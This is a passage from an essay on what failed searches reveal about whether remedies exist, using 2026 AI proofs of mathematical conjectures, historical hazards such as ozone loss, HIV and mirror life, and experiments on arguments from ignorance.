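| Period from November 2022 | Conjectures settled, 90 per cent range | 98 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

Sempere plans to count the results after each period and says he will become more sceptical of the rule if they fall outside a 99 per cent range. The three-year period ended in November 2025, and the five-year period ends in November 2027.

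The rule implies that a new conjecture has an even chance of being resolved in its first year, which is far too high for a famous one. Sempere suggests adding some imaginary years of failure to correct for this. The ranges also look too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if the 206 conjectures were independent, but a new technique could settle many of them together.

Laplace's rule and the steady rate disagree most about very old problems. Lipton (2019) points out the same conflict in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, using the "doomsday" argument, which estimates how long something will last from its age when you happen to come across it. For a conjecture that has been open for 300 years, that argument and Laplace's rule both give a 75 per cent chance that it will stay open for another century. A steady 1 per cent a year gives 37 per cent, because it doesn't count long failure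 as a sign that the problem is hard. Lipton notes that the steady rate is at least based on data, whereas the doomsday argument is generic. But problems surely differ in difficulty, so those that have lasted 300 years should be harder on average than new ones.

Specialists usually know more about a problem than how long it has been open. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer said everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved it. Hairer and his colleagues could see that a solution was close, which they could not have learned from the problem's age.

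### Settling a question and finding a method

Refuting a conjecture closes it, and Hisano and Sornette included refuted conjectures in their 60. A proof that no remedy exists would also settle the question, but the hazard would remain. If 1 per cent of problems closed each year, and half of those closed with a proof that no solution exists, the yearly chance of getting a solution would be half a per cent.

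A search for a remedy is more like a search for a mathematical object or a method. Adamczewski and Bloom describe collections of open problems that ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, which is hard to find but easy to check. The makers of one collection estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of its problems have no solution. That range is a reasonable starting probability that a solution does not exist, though people who choose problems for such a collection presumably leave out any that look hopeless.

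A method can also be simple and still easy to miss. Children learn to multiply 47 by 86 with four small multiplications: 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6. For numbers with n digits, this way takes about n² steps. The mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications:

- 4 × 8 = 32
- 7 × 6 = 42
- (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 154

Subtracting 32 and 42 from 154 leaves 80, the sum of 4 × 6 and 7 × 8, so 47 × 86 is 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly, and each doubling of their length then triples the number of small multiplications instead of quadrupling it. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about 59,000 small multiplications instead of more than a million.

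Anyone who knows school algebra can follow this trick. Most people who multiplied the long way were not looking for a faster method, so their failure to find one was almost no evidence that none existed.

### Eighty years without a better pattern

In another case, experts looked hard and still drew the wrong conclusion. The problem is to arrange a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid comes close to the maximum, which grows only barely faster than the number of points. He offered $500 for a disproof, and for eighty years nobody found a much better arrangement.

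In May 2026 a model at OpenAI found a pattern of points that disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains the result. According to Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, the new pattern gains about 1 per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. This gain is small but compounds, and the conjecture implied that no such lasting gain was possible. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version.

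The proof used algebraic number theory, which specialists had thought far-fetched for a question about points on a plane. Anyone who tried to extend the grid this way would naturally have chosen one richer number system and taken ever larger pieces of it, which only gives Erdős's old figure again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step.

Bloom listed four conditions for finding the solution. A person had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised part of number theory well. If one in five people working on the problem met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 625 would have met all four. A group of several hundred researchers might then have included nobody who could find the solution.

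Counting failed attempts can mislead when the teams share a blind spot. Most of these teams expected the conjecture to be true and spent much of their effort trying to prove it, so their failure to find a better pattern was weaker evidence that none existed than eighty years suggests. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that once mathematicians had seen the idea, they substantially improved the result within weeks, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

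### A graph that does not exist

Another of Erdős's problems had the opposite outcome. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. A colouring gives every dot a colour so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Some graphs need only two colours, and others need many.

Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked whether an infinite graph that is almost two-colourable could still need infinitely many colours. In such a graph, deleting a few lines from any piece with n dots makes that piece two-colourable, and the number of lines that must be deleted grows very slowly as n increases. They suspected that, however slowly that number grows, some such graph needs infinitely many colours.

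Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved them wrong in 2026. If the number of deleted lines grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The proof removes a few lines at a time, starting with those that create the shortest loops with an odd number of dots, until two colours are enough. It then puts the lines back in stages and uses a third colour to fix each clash, controlling where that colour goes.

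Everyone who had looked for such a graph with very slow growth was therefore bound to fail. Before 2026, an outsider could not have distinguished their failure from the failure to improve on Erdős's grid, since in both cases people had looked for an object and not found it. Expert opinion was not a reliable guide to which search was hopeless, because it was wrong about both. Experts expected that no pattern would improve on the grid, and Erdős and his colleagues expected the graph to exist.

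### A new kind of searcher

The first reports of AI systems solving Erdős problems, in October 2025, turned out to be about solutions that already existed. Real solutions followed in January 2026, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database in which only 1 to 2 per cent of AI attempts on these problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that people publicise successes and seldom publish failures.

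An estimate of detection probability must count failures as well as successes. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore fixed a list of 68 difficult problems in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

The institute then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with more money. It solved five of the 68 at least once, counting the original two:

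| Problem number | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture false | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (the graph) | Conjecture false | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Conjecture true | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Conjecture true | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Conjecture true | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

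The table shows why a few failures prove little even when the searcher is capable. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, three attempts will all fail about 30 per cent of the time. The model may well have been capable of solving some of the problems it left unsolved.

By 29 October, two months later, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's running tally, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI. The 17 included 12 of the 63 problems that no attempt had solved in Epoch AI's September report. At a steady rate of 1 per cent a year, mathematicians would be expected to solve about six or seven of the 68 in ten years.

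This supports Hisano and Sornette's warning that the rate of solution is not stable. It also limits what we can infer from decades of human failure on the remaining 51 problems. That failure is still evidence against the existence of an easy solution that specialists would recognise, but much weaker evidence against one that needs unusual patience or an unlikely combination of fields.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents as solutions to problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those two problems had therefore gone without progress for less time than it seemed.

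In October, OpenAI claimed another 372 results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third came with formal proofs. A formal proof, usually written in the programming language Lean, breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check. People still have to make sure the statement in Lean is the one they care about.

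The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library used several proof checkers to certify the statement and the proof the day after its release.

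Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He is also writing a human-readable account, but the November draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

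Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a proof about VP and VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP open since 1979. Both are impossibility results, meant to show that small arithmetic circuits cannot compute certain polynomials. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that both include Lean versions but still need independent review, and that neither settles P versus NP.

| Result from 2026 | State of the checking |
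|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture refuted | Nine outside mathematicians checked it, and there is now a Lean version |
| Five of Epoch AI's 68 problems | Epoch AI accepted only proofs that passed an automatic Lean checker |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but find it very hard to read |
| OpenAI's 372 results | About a third came with formal proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | Two independent groups of checks found no errors |
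| VP versus VNP | Both companies supplied Lean proofs, which await independent review |

Slow checking also makes the historical counts less exact. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal proof confirmed it only in November 2026. A table of waiting times could list the problem as solved in either year.

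AI systems have changed the record so fast partly because their proposed solutions were easy to check. A system that fails 98 times in 100 is still useful if a computer can throw out the failures overnight. No computer can yet certify that a drug against mirror bacteria will work in patients, or that a ban on making them will hold. A new kind of AI system might propose hundreds of remedies for a hazard, but people would still have to test them, and the tests could take longer than the search.

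## Global hazards that were named before anyone had a remedy

Nobody has a list of public hazards that dates each warning and remedy, as lists of mathematical conjectures do for problems and proofs. Such a list would be hard to compile because people disagree about when a remedy is adequate. Individual cases can still show what people believed about a remedy before they had one, how hard they searched, and what resulted. People described ozone loss, asteroid impact, HIV, nuclear attack and mirror life before anyone had an adequate remedy for them.

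### Ozone loss

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer. These gases cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, and they were popular because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

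Chemists thought of possible substitutes for CFCs almost at once. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, told Grist (2011) that any competent chemist could name a couple of dozen similar chemicals that would do less harm. Within a few years DuPont and other producers had found ways to make them. In 1979 DuPont reported that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would need ten years of research. The threat of broad regulation then faded, and the producers stopped their research within a year. When American regulators asked again in 1986, DuPont gave the same answer because it had done no more research.

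Nobody had searched for a substitute in the six years before 1986, so those years added no evidence about whether one existed, though someone who heard that there was still none after twelve years might have taken this as a bad sign. Parson also notes that audiences interpreted the same message differently. In 1979 they took it to mean that substitutes would be very hard to develop and might never work, and in 1986 that some would probably work, given several years and a higher price.

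For some products, the claim that no substitute existed was false. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) took part in the events they describe in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They report that European aerosol companies denied having alternatives while selling CFC-free products in the United States. The alternatives for cosmetic sprays were also so much cheaper that Mexico's industry switched voluntarily.

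In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required 50 per cent cuts in CFCs. The following March, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont officials thought substitutes for refrigeration were still at least five years away. According to Parson, companies made the important breakthroughs after governments had agreed on the cuts, and because the cuts were coming.

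Dialogue Earth gives the opposite account, in which technology made political action possible. It points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Both accounts of the chemistry can be true, since a company may know the right molecule for years without making it work in a refrigerator. Parson is more convincing on the order of events, because the industry protested throughout the negotiations that it had no proven alternatives.

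Andersen and colleagues estimate that similar chemicals replaced CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances in only about 15 per cent of uses. In the rest, companies changed to a different kind of technology, stopped the chemicals from escaping, or gave up nonessential products.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Forecasts of recovery have moved later over time. According to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, scientists predicted in 2006 that ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine would fall to their pre-1980 level by 2049, but in 2022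 they predicted 2066. The expected wait grew from 43 years to 44, although 16 years had passed. Better models and unexpected emissions each explain part of the change.

Some of those emissions come from chemicals that the treaty exempts because factories use them as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5 per cent of this material escapes. Reimann (2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 per cent, enough to delay recovery at middle latitudes by around seven years if nothing changes.

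The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working, because weather also affects it. The Antarctic ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex prolonged the losses (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Yet chlorine from ozone-depleting compounds in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third (Infobae, *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono*, 2026).

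### Asteroid impact

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of 66-million-year-old clay with far more iridium than ordinary rock. Astronomers already knew that asteroids could hit the Earth, but the hypothesis made impacts look like a threat to whole species, including ours.

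In 1967 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned, as a class exercise, how to stop the asteroid Icarus with nuclear explosives carried on Saturn V rockets. For years afterwards, few people worked on finding or deflecting asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. None of the asteroids it found will hit Earth in the next century.

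This search reduced the danger without deflecting any asteroids, because astronomers showed that nearly all the large ones were not heading for Earth. Smaller asteroids are still a problem. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but astronomers have found fewer than half. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people, was only about 20 metres wide, and nobody detected it beforehand.

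In September 2022 NASA tested a way of deflecting an asteroid. Its DART spacecraft, which weighed a little under 600 kilograms, crashed at about 6 kilometres a second into Dimorphos, a moon about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the moon's orbit of nearly 12 hours. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes. Rock thrown off the surface added to the push, making the total about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given.

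Dimorphos slowed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so this remedy depends on telescopes finding an asteroid early. As a rule of thumb, a pushed asteroid drifts along its orbit, away from where it would have been, by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. It may have to drift about one Earth radius, some 6,400 kilometres, to miss the Earth, which would take about 25 years if its speed changed by 2.7 millimetres a second. A heavier spacecraft, or several spacecraft, would need less time, but neither would help against an asteroid discovered a month before impact.

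The test is also weak evidence that we could deflect an asteroid like the one Alvarez described. A body 10 kilometres wide has roughly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and the same collision would barely affect it. For now, our protection against asteroids of that size is that none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth.

### HIV

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no vaccine.

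At the peak of the search for an HIV vaccine, funders were spending close to a billion dollars a year, and several candidates reached large trials. The best result came from Thailand in 2009, where a combination of two vaccines cut infections by about 31 per cent, too little for general use. Researchers then adapted that approach for South Africa and tested it on more than 5,000 people. They stopped the trial in 2020, after 129 people in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group had caught HIV. Another large trial failed in 2023.

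Drugs changed the outlook instead. A chemist had made the first, AZT, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment and put it aside when it didn't work. American regulators approved it for AIDS in 1987. Taken alone, it helped only for a while, because the virus became resistant. In 1996 doctors began combining three drugs, which the virus could not easily resist all at once, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47 per cent within a year.

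The drugs then turned out to prevent some infections, as a vaccine would. In a trial reported in 2011, early treatment of infected people cut transmission to their partners by 96 per cent. People without HIV can also take drugs to avoid infection. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, whose results appeared in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who were given twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir caught the virus, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who were given daily pills. In a second trial, mostly among men who have sex with men, 2 of the 2,179 people given lenacapavir caught it, compared with 9 of the 1,086 given pills.

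A vaccine would still be better, because lenacapavir's protection wears off when the injections stop, so health services have to keep reaching the same people. Annual deaths from AIDS-related illness fell from around 2 million to about 630,000 in the two decades to 2024, according to the United Nations, and most of the 2024 deaths were from an infection that doctors know how to control.

In 1995 a pessimist could have pointed to more than a decade of failed work on an HIV vaccine. Those failures were real evidence that a vaccine would be hard to make, but almost no evidence about whether combinations of drugs could treat HIV, because a search for vaccines was very unlikely to find such a treatment.

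### Nuclear attack

In March 1940, five years before anyone had a nuclear bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, explained in a memorandum for the British government how a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium might destroy the centre of a city. They wrote that no shelters would protect people on a large scale, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one.

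Governments have looked for a better answer ever since. The United States has spent several hundred billion dollars on missile defence. Its Safeguard system became fully operational in North Dakota in October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Four years later a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on another missile defence system, which he called Golden Dome.

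The difficulty is partly arithmetic. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of 1,500 warheads would let 75 through, enough to destroy most of a country's large cities. The main American system has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in a little over half of its tests. If the military fired four interceptors at each warhead, and each had an independent 0.55 chance of hitting, all four would miss only about 4 per cent of the time, but the 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads. A decoy that fools one interceptor will also probably fool the other three, just as ten teams with the same blind spot are little better than one.

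Unlike an asteroid, an opponent also reacts to a defence. If decoys and extra warheads cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, the attacker can offset every improvement. So decades of failure are fairly strong evidence that no shield built with anything like present technology will stop a large, determined attack. They are weaker evidence about small attacks, and they prove nothing about technology that nobody has invented.

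Countries rely on deterrence and treaties instead. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because each feared that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles. The global number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000. But the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

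Nobody knows how well deterrence works, and the record so far is too weak to justify calling it a remedy for nuclear attack. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of that would have been 46 per cent if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent if it had been 0.1 per cent a year. So 77 years without nuclear war is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, and a risk of 1 per cent a year would mean a better than even chance of war in the next 77 years.

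### Mirror life

The December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria was unusual because some of the scientists who issued it had an interest in ignoring the danger. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38 authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The group also asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria.

The response so far has been mostly discussion. Scientists and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids countries from making any microbe as a weapon, including a mirror bacterium, but it does not forbid peaceful research that might lead to one.

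Nobody has created a mirror cell, but this can't yet be credited to restraint, because nobody is able to. Promising not to make one currently requires people to give up very little. Restraint will be tested when a well-equipped laboratory could build a mirror cell within a year or two and has a reason to want one.

### Remedies of another kind

It is tempting to conclude from such cases that the remedy usually comes from an unexpected direction.

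| Hazard | Remedy that people first looked for or promised | What has reduced the danger so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Similar chemicals to replace CFCs | Mostly other technology, containment and doing without |
| Asteroid impact | Nuclear explosions | Surveys that ruled out most large impacts, plus one tested method of deflection |
| HIV | A vaccine | Drugs, for treatment and for prevention |
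| Nuclear attack | A counter-threat, then missile defence | Deterrence and treaties, to an unknown degree |
| Mirror life | No adequate countermeasure | Technical difficulty, and researchers who stopped trying |

HIV fits this pattern best, though some scientists were testing drugs within a year or so of Heckler's promise. The drugs achieved more than expected. Ozone fits if we count the number of uses, but DuPont's favoured kind of chemical did take over in many refrigerators, the use that had worried the company most. With asteroids, much of the protection came from learning that the large ones would miss Earth.

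Nuclear attack is a counterexample. At the very start, before anyone spent money on missile defence, Frisch and Peierls proposed deterring such an attack by threatening to retaliate with similar weapons, and governments still depend on that threat. The hazard of mirror life was identified too recently to count as evidence for either side.

The phrase "of another kind" is also vague. Nearly every remedy differs in some way from what people first imagined, and with hindsight we can pick whichever difference makes the story surprising. For a fair test, someone would have to write down, at the time of the warning, what kind of remedy people expected and what would count as a different kind.

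People who report that a search has failed should say which kinds of remedy it covered. In 1986, for example, it would have been useful to ask who was working on ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, as well as who was working on a new gas.

An unexpected remedy may also bring a new problem. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs are hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Countries agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047.

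### Refraining from building the hazard

Mirror bacteria, like any other hazard that does not exist yet, could be prevented if every laboratory capable of creating them held back, though the nuclear case shows how hard that can be.

Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to work on the bomb because Germany might. By late 1944 American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman ordered work on it three months later, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first. Soviet scientists were already working on one, so American restraint alone might not have kept the weapon from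 being built.

Mirror life has better prospects. A country that alone had the hydrogen bomb could threaten its rivals, whereas a country that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own people too. The expected benefits are also small. (With superhuman AI, companies and governments expect enormous benefits, which makes restraint harder.)

Coordination on ozone succeeded partly because the Montreal Protocol made it expensive to stay out. Andersen and colleagues explain that its trade barriers put pressure on countries whether they had joined or not, and that from 1990 a fund paid developing countries the extra cost of switching. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that an environmental group estimated the fund needs $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments agreed to $695 million,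 according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), down from a record $965 million for the previous three years.

Scientists can also check compliance with the treaty by sampling the air. According to KT Press, atmospheric measurements of emissions of one gas, HFC-23, differ from what countries report. Air sampling cannot detect an experiment in a closed laboratory.

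The largest difference is how much cheating a remedy can tolerate. Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by KT Press's figure, and the ozone layer can recover despite the remainder. Supersonic airliners also threatened ozone through their exhaust. Andersen and colleagues say that scientific warnings influenced the American decision to shelve plans for large fleets of them, although cost and noise mattered too, and Congress had cut off the money in 1971, before the main study was finished. Britain, France and the Soviet Union still built a small number, which did little harm. Bacteria, however, multiply, so if 199 of 200 laboratories refrained from making a mirror bacterium and the last one made it and let it escape, 99.5 per cent compliance would give no protection.

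Suppose ten laboratories could each build the organism, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them refrain for twenty years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With two laboratories it would be 67 per cent. With ten laboratories and a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent each, it would be 82 per cent. A ban can therefore work by making each laboratory less likely to go ahead or by keeping the number of capable laboratories small. Scientists are arguing about mirror ribosomes because, although harmless in themselves, they would bring more laboratories closer to being able to build a mirror cell.

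### What such histories cannot show

We can't use five hand-picked cases to estimate how often a grave hazard turns out to have a remedy, because people looking for examples tend to remember the ones with an interesting ending. Other examples are much more discouraging. Nobody knows how to prevent a supervolcanic eruption or cure a prion disease, and antibiotic resistance is still a problem even though Alexander Fleming warned about resistance to penicillin in 1945.

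Histories of remedies also seldom include false alarms, since these needed no remedy. Before the first nuclear test, for example, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until calculations showed that it could not. There are enough successes and failures on record to support either optimism or pessimism. To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to use a fixed rule to list every serious warning from a given period before checking how each one ended, as Epoch AI did with its 68 mathematical problems.

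Even a complete list would omit any hazard that caused extinction, because no one would survive to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a hazard that would destroy them unless they found a remedy in time, the historians of every surviving civilisation would report that it found one, whether 900 survived or only 10. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as a sign that the odds were good, but the historical record adds no evidence beyond the fact that they survived.

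Survivorship bias is smaller when an unremedied hazard is not always fatal. Suppose half of 1,000 civilisations find a remedy, and half of the others survive by luck. There are then 500 survivors with a remedy and 250 without. Historians in two thirds of the surviving civilisations report a remedy, although only half of all the civilisations found one.

This problem hardly affects the histories of ozone and HIV, since people would have been around to write them even if every remedy had failed. It matters much more for asteroids and for any other hazard that could kill everyone. For asteroids, we can avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon. Those craters remain whether or not anyone survives, so they give a fair count of how often large objects struck. Mirror bacteria have never existed, so there is no similar record for them.

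## Experiments on how people reason when no remedy is known

Few people who hear that a hazard has no known remedy will estimate how likely a search would have been to find one if it existed, or look for a fair sample of past warnings. Most use intuition to judge what the failure means and what to try next. Psychologists have studied these intuitions, mostly by giving students and online volunteers small tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew.

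### How convincing people find an absence

People find some arguments from ignorance stronger than others, although logic textbooks treat this kind of argument as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had participants read short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug has no side effects. Participants found the argument stronger when it cited fifty studies instead of one, and when the listener already leaned towards the conclusion. They also thought that an observed toxic effect was better evidence of danger than the absence of such effects was of safety.

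Probability theory supports at least the direction of these judgements. Suppose each study has a 0.1 chance of detecting a real side effect. Someone who starts at even odds should be 53 per cent sure that the drug is safe after one clean study, and over 99 per cent sure after fifty independent ones.

The preference for positive evidence is often reasonable too. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of toxic drugs and 10 per cent of safe ones. If half of all drugs were toxic, a flagged drug would be toxic with probability 0.86, and an unflagged drug would be safe with probability 0.69. If only 5 per cent were toxic, those probabilities would be 0.24 and 0.98, and the argument from absence would be much stronger than the argument from positive evidence.

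Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the test with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. The new dialogues were about public transport, cloning, environmental law and how children learn language. The characters cited either a good source (such as a research body) or a poor one (such as passers-by interviewed on television) instead of counting studies. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

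| What varied in the dialogue | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reliable: 5.58 | Unreliable: 3.21 |
| Claim | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Listener's starting view | "Fairly convinced": 4.47 | "Sort of believed" it: 4.32 |

The second study found the original pattern again, though the same team ran both. The source had by far the largest effect, and the listener's starting view had almost none. The negative dialogues argued, for example, that privatising transport was not beneficial, which is closer to testimony that a claim is false than to a search that found nothing.

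These ratings can't show whether people change their minds by the right amount, because a rating of 5.58 is not a probability of 0.558. The 3.21 is also odd, because the listener already believed the claim to some degree, and a poor argument for it should not have made him doubt it. Perhaps participants assumed that the speaker would have cited a better source if she had one, which would be a sensible inference from absence.

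### How complete the record is

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the problem of unknown remedies. Hahn and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that the organiser of a staff picnic says of a colleague, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has replied yet, the remark gives no information about whether Smith will come, but if everybody has replied, it means he is coming. Suppose there was initially a 50 per cent chance that Smith would come, and there is a 50 per cent chance that he has replied. The failed-search formula then gives a 67 per cent chance that he is coming. If the chance that he has replied is 90 per cent, the result rises to 91 per cent.

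A record is "epistemically closed" if it is so complete that we can treat whatever it omits as false. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a train timetable and newspaper archives that might mention a secret treaty. Some arguments relied on information in the record and others on its absence. Students always found a direct statement more convincing than an omission, but how much they trusted omissions depended on the record. In the library case, they gave an average of 6.16 out of 10 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as missing. They gave only 4.0 to the inference that the book is missing because the catalogue doesn't list it as on the shelf. Each average comes from only 18 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

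Hahn and colleagues use such results to explain why "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument. They argue that it is weak because our tests would be unlikely to detect ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. Philosophers often object that it shifts the burden of proof, which Hahn and colleagues think labels the argument as weak without explaining why. "A remedy will turn up, because nobody has proved that there isn't one" is weak for the first reason, since impossibility proofs are rare even where no remedy exists. How probable a remedy was to begin with depends on the hazard. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended this account to other traditional fallacies, whose strength also depends on their content.

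People can also learn from absences without a written record. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, asked how people tell an event that has not happened yet from one that never happens. An absence should count for more when it would be surprising if the event were possible. An ordinary die has only an 11 per cent chance of showing no six in twelve throws, so if a six-sided die shows none, that is fairly good evidence that it doesn't have one. With a twenty-sided die, any given face has a 54 per cent chance of not appearing in twelve throws, so its absence is weak evidence. In two experiments, people's judgements broadly followed this rule.

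These findings are encouraging, but the participants knew how many studies there were or had some idea how complete a timetable is. Someone who reads that scientists have found no remedy for a hazard usually doesn't learn how many looked, for how long or where. Even a perfect reasoner would have to guess how likely those searches were to find a remedy if one existed, and the experiments do not show how well people make that guess.

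### Remedies that take something away

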